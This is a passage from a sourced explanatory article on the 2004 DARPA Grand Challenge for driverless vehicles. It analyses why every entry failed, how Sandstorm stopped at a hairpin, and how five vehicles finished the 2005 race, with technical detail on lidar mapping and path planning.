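# The 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, the desert race that no driverless vehicle finished

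## The contest, its rules and what happened on race day

The 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, from Barstow in California to Primm, just over the Nevada line. The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held it on 13 March and offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle covered the roughly 142 miles fastest, within a ten-hour limit. Nobody won, and the vehicle that went farthest, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, stopped after 7.4 miles, about 5 per cent of the way. In a second race nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. How much we can infer from that improvement about the pace of progress in AI depends a good deal on why the vehicles failed the first time.

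Accounts of the race differ on the length of the best run (7.3 to 7.5 miles) and of the course (142 to 150 miles). DARPA's race-day note on Sandstorm gives 7.4 miles for the run, and its reports to Congress give 142 miles for the course.

### Why DARPA held a race

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, a one-page sheet on the legal basis of the race, quotes that goal beside a later law that let defence agencies award cash prizes. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) explained that in 2003 it had reviewed a National Academy of Engineering study of prize competitions, consulted military leaders and decided to use its new prize authority for driverless ground vehicles.

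The usual method, paying contractors and universities, had gone slowly. By 2002 more than a decade of military-funded research had yielded only "a few slow and clumsy prototypes", according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004) wrote in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, the Carnegie Mellon team's technical report, that robots could already drive fast on highways, where the ground is regular and well structured, and slowly over many kinds of off-road terrain. Attempts to drive fast off-road had had limited success.

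Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), an eyewitness report on the race, recounts what DARPA programme manager Larry Jackel found in off-road trials he had overseen beforehand. The best systems could get a vehicle through woods or thick grass, but they had trouble with fallen logs and thickets of large bushes. Vehicles also would not cross shallow puddles or tall weeds because they misidentified them as barriers. At least one vehicle in the Mojave race had similar trouble with bushes.

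Twelve days after the race, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, gave Congress two reasons for holding it. DARPA wanted to promote technology that would let robots drive in supply convoys, and to involve people who would never ordinarily work on a defence problem (*Statement by Dr. Tony Tether*, 2004). Route Fifty quoted him as saying, "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." *15 Teams Qualify for Mojave Robot Race* (Spagat, 2004) had reported on 12 March, before the race, that many participants thought it likely nobody would finish in time, which suggests that Tether's remark was not just hindsight. Tether put the cost of the event at about $13 million, including the prize, and guessed that the teams' own research was worth four or five times as much.

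### The task

DARPA defined the route by waypoints, GPS positions that a vehicle had to pass. The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* describes a corridor that follows a straight line from each waypoint to the next and extends a permitted distance on either side. DARPA set a width and a speed limit for each segment, and a vehicle that crossed the corridor's edge faced immediate disqualification. The final route had 2,586 waypoints, or about one every 290 feet.

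To cover 142 miles in ten hours, a vehicle had to average at least 14.2 mph, including stops. A human driver would find that easy on a road, but shortly before the race the Lawrence Journal-World's *Robotic vehicles challenged by race across rugged desert* reported that an average of 15 mph across desert trails had "eluded major defense companies".

The corridor along the waypoints could contain ditches, rocks, open water and other vehicles. In the rules, DARPA promised only that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get over or around whatever was there. The rules also excluded brute force, because DARPA did not want an enormous machine that drove in a straight line and flattened everything in its way.

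Teams learned the route only on the morning of the race. An official handed Carnegie Mellon a CD with the waypoints at 3:20 a.m., a little over three hours before the first start, according to Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. Once a vehicle had left the start, nobody could steer it remotely or reboot its computers. The only outside control was a radio emergency stop, which DARPA staff following each entry in a manned vehicle could use to pause or disable it. They paused vehicles to prevent accidents and to keep them out of one another's way.

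A vehicle had to track its position and detect what lay ahead at the same time. It calculated a position estimate, meaning its location and orientation, by combining GPS with motion sensors. For detection, most teams used radar at long range and either stereo cameras or lidar closer in. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Much of this hardware was commercial, and according to Route Fifty, the real differences between entries were in the software that turned sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking.

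The lidars shared a weakness, which was that they were all line scanners, as John Nagle, who worked on a rival entry that did not reach the race, noted in his *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*. A line scanner measures along one line at a time, so the software must build its picture of the ground from successive scans while the vehicle bounces. Team CIMAR, from the University of Florida and a Utah company, mounted one on a spinning shaft to scan in three dimensions, but most teams had no such system.

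### From 106 applications to 13 attempts

DARPA received 106 applications. *Racing Toward Robotics* (Lawlor, 2004) reported that the agency planned at one point to cap the field at 20, then dropped the cap. DARPA invited 25 teams to a qualifying event at the California Speedway in Fontana, and by Tether's count 21 vehicles turned up. One ran on tracks, one was a motorcycle and one weighed 16 tons. High-school students had built one, while Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had put an estimated $3 million of parts and labour into Sandstorm.

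The qualifying course was flat and 1.36 miles long, with gravel pits, metal rods and other barriers. Accounts conflict on how many vehicles completed it. Spagat named seven: Sandstorm and the entries of Caltech, Virginia Tech, Digital Auto Drive, SciAutonics II, TerraMax and Axion Racing. But Urmson and colleagues wrote that their team was the only one to qualify under the original specification.

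The order of events explains most of the discrepancy. Sandstorm was the only vehicle to complete the course in the first session, on 9 March, as Carnegie Mellon's *Sandstorm Qualifies for $1 Million DARPA Grand Challenge* announced the next day. DARPA then relaxed the rules, according to a Wired News story relayed in Lemonodor's blog post *DARPA Rules Relaxed?* (11 March 2004). The same post quotes a DARPA status report in which SciAutonics II, Caltech and Virginia Tech had also completed the course, bringing the total to four. In the status report, TerraMax had "nearly" completed the course and Axion and Digital Auto Drive had completed part of it, yet all three appear among Spagat's finishers on 12 March. Either they completed it on a later attempt before the trials closed, or they counted as finishers under the relaxed rules.

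DARPA admitted eight vehicles that had not finished the trials. A spokeswoman told Spagat that the main criterion was whether a vehicle endangered people or the environment, so admission did not mean that DARPA expected the vehicle to cross a desert. The safety standard was also somewhat flexible, since DARPA admitted TerraMax, a huge military truck that had rammed a parked minivan during the trials.

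Of the 15 vehicles selected, two withdrew just before the start, leaving 13 to attempt the course. One of the two was the Blue Team's motorcycle, which fell over because its operator forgot to switch on the gyroscope that kept it upright.

The vehicles started at least five minutes apart from 6:30 a.m., and those that DARPA rated most likely to finish went first. The race was over by 11:30. In the table, the distances for the first eight vehicles come from Lawlor, and most of the causes come from Nagle, who copied many of them from DARPA's status notes.

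| Team | Finished qualifying course? | Miles | What ended the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Sandstorm) | Yes | 7.4 | Went off course on a switchback and stuck on a berm |
| SciAutonics II | Yes | 6.7 | Drove into an embankment and stuck |
| Digital Auto Drive (Team DAD) | Yes | 6.0 | Stuck on a rock after an official pause |
| Golem Group | No | 5.2 | Too little throttle for a steep hill |
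| Team Caltech | Yes | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back |
| Team TerraMax | Yes | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not proceed |
| SciAutonics I | No | 0.75 | Left the route and did not find it again |
| Team CIMAR | No | 0.45 | Became entangled in wire |
| Team ENSCO | No | 0 | Rolled over near the start |
| Team CajunBot | No | 0 | Hit a wall on leaving the starting chute |
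| Axion Racing | Yes | 0 | Turned the wrong way in the start area |
| Virginia Tech | Yes | 0 | Brakes locked |
| Palos Verdes High School | No | 0 | Hit a concrete barrier |
| Team TerraHawk | No | – | Withdrew |
| Blue Team | No | – | Withdrew |

Completing a lap of the speedway in qualifying was weak evidence of how a vehicle would perform in the desert. Of the seven vehicles that completed it, two never left the start area on race day and two more stopped within a mile and a half. The Golem Group's vehicle, which had not completed the lap, went farther than all four. Speed and clean driving in qualifying may have been better evidence. Scientific American named Sandstorm, SciAutonics II and Caltech as the fastest and cleanest in qualifying, and Sandstorm and SciAutonics II went farthest in the race.

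The mileages also need careful interpretation, because some parts of the course were harder than others. There were seven turns in the first three miles, and at the fifth mile the road became narrow and steep. Scientific American described the route beyond the mountains as flatter, straighter and easier. If so, a vehicle that survived the switchbacks might have gone much farther. Nagle thought instead that the vehicles had failed on a relatively flat stretch, with whole mountain ranges still to cross. He was surely right that nobody had learned much about endurance, since no vehicle ran for long and the weather was mild.

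### How the other vehicles failed

Five of the 13 vehicles got no farther than just beyond the start area. Virginia Tech's vehicle, which resembled a golf cart, locked its brakes and did not move. The Palos Verdes students' modified Acura hit a barrier almost at once. One of the students, a sixteen-year-old, told The Washington Times (2004) that the question had always been how far you could get. Axion's Jeep wandered until the judges disqualified it. CajunBot, an all-terrain vehicle, ran about 20 yards and sideswiped a concrete block. Its team had programmed it to understeer to allow for the dirt road.

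ENSCO's six-wheeled vehicle left the starting gate fast, ran into the bushes beside the road and kept going for a few hundred yards. It flipped over while steering back toward the road and began to leak fuel. A team member conceded to Route Fifty that they might have built it to go a bit faster than necessary.

A few more weeks of testing on dirt might have exposed most of these faults, and they are weak evidence about whether a computer could drive across a desert. The eight vehicles that left the start area are better evidence. Tether told Congress that four of them had gone five to seven miles and the other four "roughly one mile", though CIMAR had gone less than half a mile.

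Tom Strat, DARPA's deputy programme manager for the race, said some vehicles followed the waypoints very accurately but could not sense obstacles ahead. Others, he said, sensed obstacles well but had trouble following the waypoints, or were "scared of their own shadow" and reacted to obstacles that did not exist, which engineers call false positives. Warner Williams, whose Team Phantasm missed the final field, told Route Fifty that his idea was to "let the GPS fight with the radar for control of the vehicle". A vehicle controlled this way will drive into things if the GPS overrides the radar too often, and will not drive at all if the radar overrides the GPS too often.

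CIMAR's failure comes closest to the first fault Strat described. Its vehicle was still inside the corridor, running parallel to a trail, when it drove into barbed wire and stopped. Caltech's SUV also failed at a fence, though its fault was the caution its team had programmed into it. It stopped every 30 seconds or so to recalculate its course. At mile 1.3 it veered off, went through the fence, tried to return and could not.

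TerraMax is the clearest case of the second fault. According to DARPA's note, the truck several times sensed bushes near the road, backed up and corrected itself, until at mile 1.2 it could go no farther. The bushes were no real obstacle to a 16-ton truck. Don Verhoff of the TerraMax team gave Route Fifty a different explanation. He said the truck strayed slightly off the path, its sensor data overwhelmed the operating system, and the computer rebooted and could no longer place the truck on its route map. The truck then reversed to try to find its position, and crossed the path without recognising it. The two accounts are compatible, since DARPA's staff were watching from outside and could not have seen a reboot. Verhoff himself told Lawlor that a vehicle must be able to quickly tell a three-foot rock from a three-foot tumbleweed.

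SciAutonics I left the course after three-quarters of a mile and sat for 90 minutes, searching for the route with its sensors, before DARPA disabled it. Under the April 2003 rules, a vehicle that left the corridor was immediately disqualified, so DARPA had either softened that rule by race day or chose not to enforce it strictly.

The Golem Group's Ford pickup, which Richard Mason had largely paid for with his winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, started second to last and drove 5.2 miles before stalling on a steep hill. The team had set the throttle actuator to press the accelerator no more than halfway, which was too little for the slope, so the failure had little to do with perception. DARPA waited 50 minutes before disabling the truck.

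Team DAD's pickup also needed more throttle, though accounts of why it got stuck differ. Brothers David and Bruce Hall had entered the truck, which sensed the terrain with only a pair of video cameras, a method that professional roboticists at the event had not expected to get far. According to DARPA's note, officials paused it at mile 6.0 to let a tow truck through, and when it moved off again it caught on a rock the size of a football. Bruce Hall told Scientific American that the truck came to a fork, steered between left and right, and got the rock under a front wheel. It "didn't know to hit the gas hard" to climb over, he said, and he did not blame the pause. Nagle guessed that the pause had blinded the vehicle, because a system that infers depth from its own motion gets no data at a standstill. But a pair of cameras can in principle measure depth without moving, so Hall's account seems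 better. Still, the pause means that six miles may understate what the truck could do.

SciAutonics II was a desert buggy from engineers at the Israeli defence contractor Elbit. At the first road crossing, it passed cleanly through a gate where both Sandstorm and Caltech's SUV hit the fence. On the mountain switchbacks it began to drift towards the outside of its programmed path, and at mile 6.7 it wedged itself into the mountainside. Sandstorm got stuck a little farther up the same trail at about the same time. Scientific American reported that the two teams talked afterwards and suspected that both failures stemmed from the way the vehicles relied on GPS.

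## How Sandstorm drove and why it stopped at mile 7.4

The two teams were partly right to suspect GPS. GPS error helped push Sandstorm off the trail, but just before that, the software had thrown away laser data that showed the trail correctly. Urmson and colleagues reconstructed this from the vehicle's logs in their technical report. Urmson retold the story in his doctoral thesis, *Navigation Regimes for Off-Road Autonomy* (2005), and added data from testing.

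### Planning the route before the start

Sandstorm was a 1986 military Humvee whose team tried to plan as much of its driving as possible on a map. Over several months they collected about 650 gigabytes of maps, aerial photographs and elevation data, covering roughly 50,000 square miles around the likely route. They also drove many of the trails and recorded GPS tracks accurate to less than a metre.

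Public maps were too crude to steer by. The team's leader, Whittaker (2004), wrote in *High Performance Robotic Traverse of Desert Terrain* that such maps might misplace a typical feature by 10 metres, and that they showed some trails that did not exist and left out some real ones. Team members spent about 1,000 hours correcting the road data by hand and still did not trust it. They gave up on perfecting a map of the whole region and prepared to perfect only the map of the route, once DARPA had revealed it. Urmson estimated that the route covered about 0.02 per cent of the region.

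On race morning a program computed a first path on a one-metre grid, minimising the expected travel time. It strongly favoured ground the team had already driven, and ranked open desert with a recorded GPS track above a highway without one. Fourteen people then divided the route among themselves, compared the path with photographs and terrain models, moved points that looked wrong, and set the speeds. A server kept estimating the finishing time so that supervisors could scale the speeds to meet a target time. According to Scientific American, no other entry carried such detailed instructions.

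With a route this precise, the onboard software only had to shift the planned path slightly left or right to avoid obstacles missing from the maps and to correct for errors in the position estimate.

### Looking ahead

Sandstorm's main sensor was a long-range line scanner that covered an arc of 60 degrees. At long range, a slight tilt greatly shifts the spot where the laser meets the ground, so a scanner bolted to a bouncing truck gives confusing data. The team therefore put the scanner on a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancelled the vehicle's pitching and rolling. The gimbal also turned the scanner into bends and tilted it over the tops of hills, where a fixed one would have pointed off the road or at the sky.

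The software decided how far ahead to point the scanner from the distance the vehicle would need to stop:

d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and ground, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Sandstorm's top speed in the race was 36 mph, or 16.1 metres per second. If μ is 0.5, a value Urmson used for illustration, the stopping distance at that speed is 16.1² / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81), or about 26 metres. At half the speed, the distance is a quarter as long. The formula leaves out reaction time, and half a second of delay would add another 8 metres at top speed.

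The scanner could measure out to 75 metres when the vehicle stood still, but Urmson put its effective range in use at 25 metres. So at top speed, Sandstorm could not have stopped for an obstacle that had just come into range. At 15 mph, close to its average for the race, it would have needed only about 8 metres to stop, so the short range was not a problem for most of the run.

The race software could steer Sandstorm around obstacles but could not stop it for them. During qualifying, a separate program had used two short-range scanners in the front bumper to stop Sandstorm when something blocked its path. The team removed that program for the race because it also reported gentle slopes as obstacles.

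Urmson later defended swerving as a strategy for fast driving. The distance needed to swerve around an obstacle of a given size grows roughly in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. But swerving is safe only if the driver knows in advance that nothing on the route is too wide to get around, so the strategy depends on good maps. The team also relied on swerving partly out of necessity. It had selected sensors that would let Sandstorm always stop in time, but technical problems and a tight schedule left the vehicle with a much shorter sensing range.

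The same problems left Sandstorm without most of its backups. Before the race, Urmson had told the trade magazine Machine Design that if the main laser failed, the vehicle would switch to its other lidar or its radar, then to stereo cameras, and finally to GPS alone. On race day it navigated with only the main laser and GPS. The team could not get clean enough data from the radar, and had not fully integrated the cameras because the cameras struggled in changing light. The cameras would have been little help early on, since Sandstorm was driving east into the rising sun and glare ruined much of the imagery. Radar probably would not have helped much either, because its main advantage was that it could penetrate dust, and Sandstorm started first on a calm day.

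Sandstorm did not use its most powerful computer, a four-processor Itanium server, in the race. The team had bought it to run a planner that would simulate how the vehicle would move over the ground ahead before choosing a path, but ran out of time to write the planner. Route Fifty nonetheless reported that Itanium processors controlled the vehicle.

### From a laser scan to the steering wheel

The software scored each scan separately. For every point where the laser had hit the ground, it fitted a straight line to the neighbouring points across one vehicle's width. It then measured how steeply the line sloped, how far the points scattered around it, and how much the ground rose in the direction of travel. It converted each measurement to a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe) and kept the highest.

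Next, the software grouped the low-cost points into drivable regions and measured how far the centre of the region lay from the planned path. It used that distance to adjust the path's sideways offset:

new offset = old offset + K₁ × distance + K₂ × change in distance

The team tuned the constants K₁ and K₂. Small constants keep a noisy scan from jerking the vehicle about, but they also slow its response to a real obstacle. Finally, the path tracker picked a point farther along the shifted path and steered towards it in an arc. This method, called pure pursuit, is simple and stable, but it tends to cut corners.

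The software's main weakness was that it kept no map of what it had scanned. It treated an obstacle as if it lay where the current scan crossed the path, even when the obstacle was nearer or farther along. This did little harm on most trails. A bank or a strip of rough ground runs along the edge for some distance, so one scan looks much like the next, and the path settles between the two edges. But a fence post appears suddenly and takes up almost no length of trail, so by the time the software had shifted the path, the shift could be in the wrong place.

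Two filters also discarded suspicious scans. The team had added them early in testing, when the gimbal sometimes pointed the wrong way. One rejected a scan if the centre of its drivable region was less than one metre or more than three metres from the previous centre. The other rejected a scan if the new centre was too far to the side. When the filters rejected the laser data, the software went back to following the planned path by GPS, without checking whether that path was on the road.

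### The first five incidents

Sandstorm drove without trouble until 8:43 into its run, when it reached a road crossing slightly to the left of an opening about 3.6 metres wide. The opening left the 2.2-metre-wide vehicle about 70 centimetres on each side. The scanner detected both fence posts. The software bent the path to the right, but it placed the bend beyond the post, and the heavily damped steering correction barely moved the final path. Sandstorm hit the post. At 9:02 it hit another post at a second gate on the same crossing, again after correctly classifying the gate as an obstacle.

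At 10:36 the vehicle stopped for about five seconds. The race software could not have commanded this stop, and five seconds was the shortest time the vehicle would stay still after a pause command. Urmson and colleagues therefore suspected a false signal from the emergency stop, which had caused similar halts in testing. The emergency stop's supplier blamed electromagnetic interference.

Sandstorm set off again slowly and, about 40 metres on, hit a third post at 10:57. This one was reinforced, and the vehicle pushed against it for almost two minutes before knocking it over. The scanner had detected this post as well, and the low speed gave Sandstorm more time to react, but it still hit the post.

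Nagle drew a different conclusion from the broken fence. Carnegie Mellon had "the fanciest single-line scanner ever built" and had still hit an obvious obstacle, so he thought the problem needed a true 3D scanner. The logs show, however, that the line scanner found the posts every time. His better argument was that a line scanner gets only one chance to see any patch of ground. This makes it more important for the software to remember what the scanner has found, which Sandstorm's software failed to do.

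Sandstorm then followed a winding trail without further trouble until 23:22, when it drifted left and struck a large boulder, which knocked the steering sharply to the left and sent the vehicle off the trail. The recovery software worked well here. It backed the vehicle up, pointed it along the route and, after overshooting the trail once, got it going again. The shock mounts also worked, keeping the peak vertical acceleration of the electronics below 2 g.

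The scanner had also detected the boulder, and the software was following the road correctly before the impact. But the plan limited how far the software could move the path sideways, and at this spot the permitted strip narrowed to one metre. The planned route ran about a metre to the left of the road's centre, so the narrowing strip forced Sandstorm off the good part of the road and into the rock.

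In their list of lessons, Urmson and colleagues blame the boundaries DARPA specified. But their own plot of the incident shows DARPA's corridor extending beyond the one-metre strip, so this explanation seems too generous to the team. The team's route-editing program displayed a safety corridor two metres narrower than DARPA's, which may explain the tighter limit. Whatever its source, the safety margin left Sandstorm no room to avoid a rock it had detected.

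### The hairpin

At 25:11 Sandstorm came to a tight hairpin in the switchbacks near Daggett. It entered on the outside of the bend, then cut towards the inside until its left wheels dropped off the edge.

The trouble began because the planned path went around the bend as a chain of straight segments, with a sharp change of angle instead of a smooth curve. The abrupt turn triggered the filters, which began rejecting good laser scans. When Urmson and colleagues replayed the rejected scans, they found that the software had still classified the ground reasonably and that the trail was clearly visible in the data.

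Sandstorm now followed the path by GPS alone, and three errors all pushed it in the same direction:

- The position estimate was off, which shifted the path towards the inside of the bend.
- The straight segments of the planned path cut across the curve.
- The path tracker cut the corner further, as pure pursuit tends to do.

Together the three errors put Sandstorm 1.5 to 2 metres to the left of the road's centre. The team judged that they had contributed about equally, or some 50 to 70 centimetres each. No single error of that size looks large enough to end the run on a trail wide enough for a Humvee. Urmson and colleagues thought that Sandstorm would probably have survived with no GPS error, but also that the error was small enough for the software to have corrected if it had used the laser data. They noted that every incident had happened near high-voltage power lines and wanted to know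 whether the lines had disturbed the position estimate, though they doubted that GPS error was the root cause of any of the incidents.

With its wheels over the edge, Sandstorm slid along the berm until it hit a large rock buried in the soil and came to rest on its belly. It then spun its wheels for 400 seconds and melted the rubber off the front tyres. When the crew in the chase vehicle triggered the emergency stop, the brakes clamped the front half-shafts (the short axles that drive the wheels) while the wheels were still spinning fast, and both shafts snapped.

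### Other explanations

Public accounts of the stop were simpler. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* said that Sandstorm "misjudged" a switchback by six inches and its outside tyres went over the road's edge. The logged error from the road's centre was about ten times larger, though six inches might describe how far a tyre overhung the edge, and the vehicle left the trail on the inside of the bend. Another Carnegie Mellon account said the collision with the berm broke the half-shafts. According to the technical report, they broke minutes later, so the damage resulted from the failure rather than causing it.

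Jay Gowdy, the team's technical adviser, gave reporters a more elaborate version, which appeared in both the earlier race report and Route Fifty's *Robot racers*. He said Sandstorm knocked off its front fender, lost its sensors, and veered off course because it had only GPS left to navigate by. He was right that the vehicle was running on GPS at the end, but the main scanner sat on the gimbal, well away from the fender, and was still recording usable data in the hairpin. The fence posts may well have damaged the scanners in the bumper, but the race software did not use them. Gowdy also co-wrote the technical report, so its account is best read as the team's correction of what he said before anyone had studied the logs.

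Neither Urmson and colleagues nor Urmson, writing alone, lists speed among the reasons Sandstorm stopped at the hairpin. The errors they do list would also have pulled a slower vehicle to the inside of the turn.

Whittaker's explanation was that Sandstorm's navigation system had never fully recovered from a rollover in Nevada the week before the race. "We were wounded from the start," he told Carnegie Mellon. Before that rollover, Sandstorm had been traveling at roughly 50 mph when it reached a place where its planned route overlapped itself. The path tracker issued inconsistent commands, and the vehicle turned very sharply and rolled.

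The rollover forced the team to fit a backup scanner that took only 15 scans a second. The original had taken about 20, the rate the team had designed its filters for, and the manufacturer's specification was 50. Because of the slower rate, the software discarded laser data several times during the race when Sandstorm accelerated to high speed. This was dangerous, but it happened on easy ground, and Urmson and colleagues found no sign that the scanner had contributed to any of the six incidents. The team must also have lost working days it badly needed because of the rollover. But the faults that ended the run were in the software and the planned route, and a faster scanner would probably not have prevented the failure.

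### How close it was, and what the team learned

Sandstorm averaged over 15 mph, which would have met the time limit with about half an hour to spare. Machine Design reported that the team had expected a much faster 25 mph. Sandstorm might not have kept up even the lower speed for all 142 miles, because it had gone wrong six times in 7.4 miles and the full course was 19 times as long.

The team had never tested Sandstorm over the full race distance. In a month in Nevada, it drove more than 440 kilometres on its own, at an average of about 20 mph. Its two longest runs, out and back along the same desert road, were 45 kilometres each, or about a fifth of the race, and included a few emergency stops. These runs show that Sandstorm could go farther than 7.4 miles on a good day, but they don't suggest that it was ready to reach the finish in Primm.

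Urmson and colleagues drew five lessons. The one most directly tied to the failures was that the vehicle must build a map from its scans as it drives. A map would have placed the fence posts correctly and made the filters unnecessary. They also concluded that the software must allow for measurement error when it enforces a boundary, since a boundary drawn a metre out of place had steered Sandstorm into the boulder.

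The team learned from the rollover to take the vehicle's dynamics seriously. Software that accounted for how sharply Sandstorm could turn at a given speed could have rejected the command that tipped it over. Whittaker described simulating each candidate path for this purpose as one of the project's innovations, but the team never finished the planner that would have done it.

Another lesson was that accurate maps greatly simplify the driving software, because a vehicle with a good route does not need to search its way out of large dead ends. The race only partly supports this. The detailed route was probably a major reason Sandstorm went farther than any other vehicle, but the route was wrong at both the boulder and the hairpin, and the software gave it priority over correct scanner readings.

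The last lesson was that the team had needed more time. In early December 2003 Sandstorm drove four miles guided only by GPS, which the team considered an important first step. Three months later it entered the race without some of its planned features and with software that nobody had fully verified. For the next attempt, the team would already have a working vehicle and could develop software on it while building another.

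## How five vehicles finished nineteen months later

Carnegie Mellon did build a second vehicle, H1ghlander, and on 8 October 2005 both it and Sandstorm completed a 132-mile desert course. Neither won. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, finished in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. H1ghlander came third, and Kat-5, entered by an insurance company in Louisiana, came fourth. (The official winning time in DARPA's report is 6:53:08. The Stanford team's own article gives 6:53:58.)

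TerraMax, the truck that had repeatedly backed away from bushes in 2004, also finished, but it exceeded the ten-hour limit. DARPA stopped it at sunset, about 80 miles in, to protect the crew following it. It stayed there overnight with its engine running and its computers in control, then completed the route the next morning.

| Team | Miles, 2005 | Miles, 2004 | Time, or reported reason for stopping |
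|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Stanley) | 132 | – | 6:53:08 |
| Red Team (Sandstorm) | 132 | 7.4 | 7:04:50 |
| Red Team Too (H1ghlander) | 132 | – | 7:14:00 |
| Gray Team (Kat-5) | 132 | – | 7:30:16 |
| TerraMax | 132 | 1.2 | 12:51, over the limit |
| ENSCO | 81 | 0 | Bent frame, then a burst tyre |
| Axion Racing | 66 | 0 | Stuck in sand, possibly after suspension failure |
| Virginia Tech (Cliff) | 44 | 0 | Motor failure |
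| Virginia Tech (Rocky) | 39 | – | Generator cut out on a steep hill |
| Desert Buckeyes | 29 | – | – |
| Insight Racing | 26 | – | – |
| Team DAD | 26 | 6.0 | Loose lidar wire |
| Mojavaton | 23 | – | – |
| Golem Group | 22 | 5.2 | Software crash |
| CajunBot | 17 | 0 | Brake motor burned out |
| SciAutonics | 16 | 6.7 and 0.75 | Software fault |
| CIMAR | 14 | 0.45 | Wrong GPS accuracy data; drove into a bush |
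| IVST | 14 | – | Unstable steering control |
| Princeton | 10 | – | Software bug |
| Cornell | 9 | – | Could not reverse away from a guard rail |
| Caltech | 8 | 1.3 | Veered off when GPS returned |
| MonsterMoto | 7 | – | – |
| MITRE | 1 | – | False positives from dust |

DARPA told Congress that all but one of the 23 vehicles had beaten the best distance of 2004. It is unclear whether MonsterMoto did, because DARPA rounded its distance to 7 miles and Sandstorm's 2004 record was 7.4. All eleven teams that raced in both years went farther the second time.

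### Stanford's fifteen months

Stanford had not entered the first race. Its team formed in July 2004 and grew to about 50 people, including engineers from Volkswagen, which supplied the car. According to *Stanley*, the team's account of the vehicle (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the team treated the race as a software problem because of the 2004 results and DARPA's promise that an ordinary pickup could manage the course.

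The team wanted a complete but crude system driving early so that it could spend most of its time testing. On 1 December 2004 Stanley drove 8.5 miles of the old race course, slightly farther than Sandstorm had gone. Its speed never exceeded about 8 mph, little more than half what the race had required. A safety driver sat inside during tests and could take over the steering, throttle or brakes. In December the driver had to do so about once a mile.

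In early July 2005 Stanley drove the whole 2004 course, probably with human help. Thrun and colleagues put the average distance between human interventions that month at 20 miles, or about seven interventions over the 142-mile course. If failures came at random at that rate, the chance of a run without any would have been about one in a thousand. The average may include harder tests elsewhere, but an unassisted run is still very unlikely.

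By the autumn Stanley was much more reliable. It drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, including a single 200-mile run on a looped test course, which was longer than either race. The team then stopped changing the software. Stanley had by this time driven more than 1,200 miles under computer control, compared with the roughly 270 miles Sandstorm had driven in Nevada before the 2004 race.

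Driving 418 miles without a failure did not guarantee that a vehicle would finish the race. If failures were random, a vehicle that failed once every 140 miles on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one, but only about a 40 per cent chance of completing a 132-mile race.

### Mapping the ground with line scanners

Stanley's roof carried five forward-facing line scanners, tilted at different angles so that each scanned the road at a different distance. The software used the position estimate to place every laser point in the same three-dimensional frame and collected the points on a grid. It marked a grid cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, as drivable if the cell had readings but no such pair, and as unknown if the cell had no readings. The planner treated unknown cells as drivable, which kept Stanley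 from swerving around puddles that returned no laser signal.

In this simple form, the method nearly drove the car off the road. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt moves a laser point by about 26 centimetres, and the software treated a step of 15 centimetres as an obstacle. Two scans of the same flat ground could therefore make the software detect an obstacle that did not exist. Better motion sensors would have removed the error, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

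The team found that the false steps followed a pattern: the more time had passed between two scans, the larger the error tended to be. So the software replaced the simple height comparison with a statistical test:

P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the heights of two nearby points, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle, and α is a confidence threshold. The software modeled the error in the height difference as normally distributed, with variance proportional to the time between the scans.

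Suppose that δ is 15 centimetres, that the software requires 95 per cent confidence, and that the error between two scans has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A step must then measure about 23 centimetres before it counts as an obstacle. If four times as long passes between the scans, the standard deviation doubles and the step must measure about 31 centimetres. (Thrun and colleagues give 0.05 as an example of α. Read literally, that would make the software report more false obstacles as uncertainty grew, so they presumably meant a 5 per cent chance of error.)

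The team set these values using driving data rather than by hand. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. Many of the side strips were flat and harmless, but the labels were good enough for tuning. A search program then adjusted one value at a time and kept each change that made the map agree better with the labels.

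With the simple test, the software marked 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground as obstacles. With the statistical test and learned parameters, it marked 0.002 per cent on separate data. Lecture slides from the Stanford Racing Team (2011) give 0.02 per cent, so one of the two figures probably has a misplaced zero. Either way, false positives became at least 600 times rarer. The team credited the improvement to "learning", but it had changed both the test and its parameters, so the comparison does not show how much the learning contributed by itself.

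Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron (2006), in *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving*, called the method an essential component of the race. That seems right, because a car that mistakes one-eighth of good road for obstacles cannot go far, and false positives had stopped or delayed several vehicles in 2004.

Stanley's success also contradicts Nagle's June 2004 verdict that line scanners "aren't going to solve this problem". Each scanner measured a given strip of ground only once, so the Stanford team mounted five, aimed at different distances, and stored their measurements. In the 2005 race, Team DAD's truck carried the true 3D scanner that Nagle wanted, a rotating lidar with 64 sensors. A loose wire disabled it after 26 miles, so the race was a poor test of whether the lidar was better than line scanners.

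### Seeing farther, slowing down and keeping to the middle

The laser map reached about 22 metres ahead, which the team considered enough for driving at up to 25 mph. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, with the same friction, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and 25 metres from 35 mph, not counting reaction time. The team thought it would need to reach 35 mph to complete the race, so it added a colour camera that could often detect the road more than 70 metres away.

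Stanley's camera software learned what the road looked like as the vehicle drove. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had identified as drivable, located the same patch in the camera image, and modelled its colours. Then it looked for similar colours farther away. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the software adapted in under a second.

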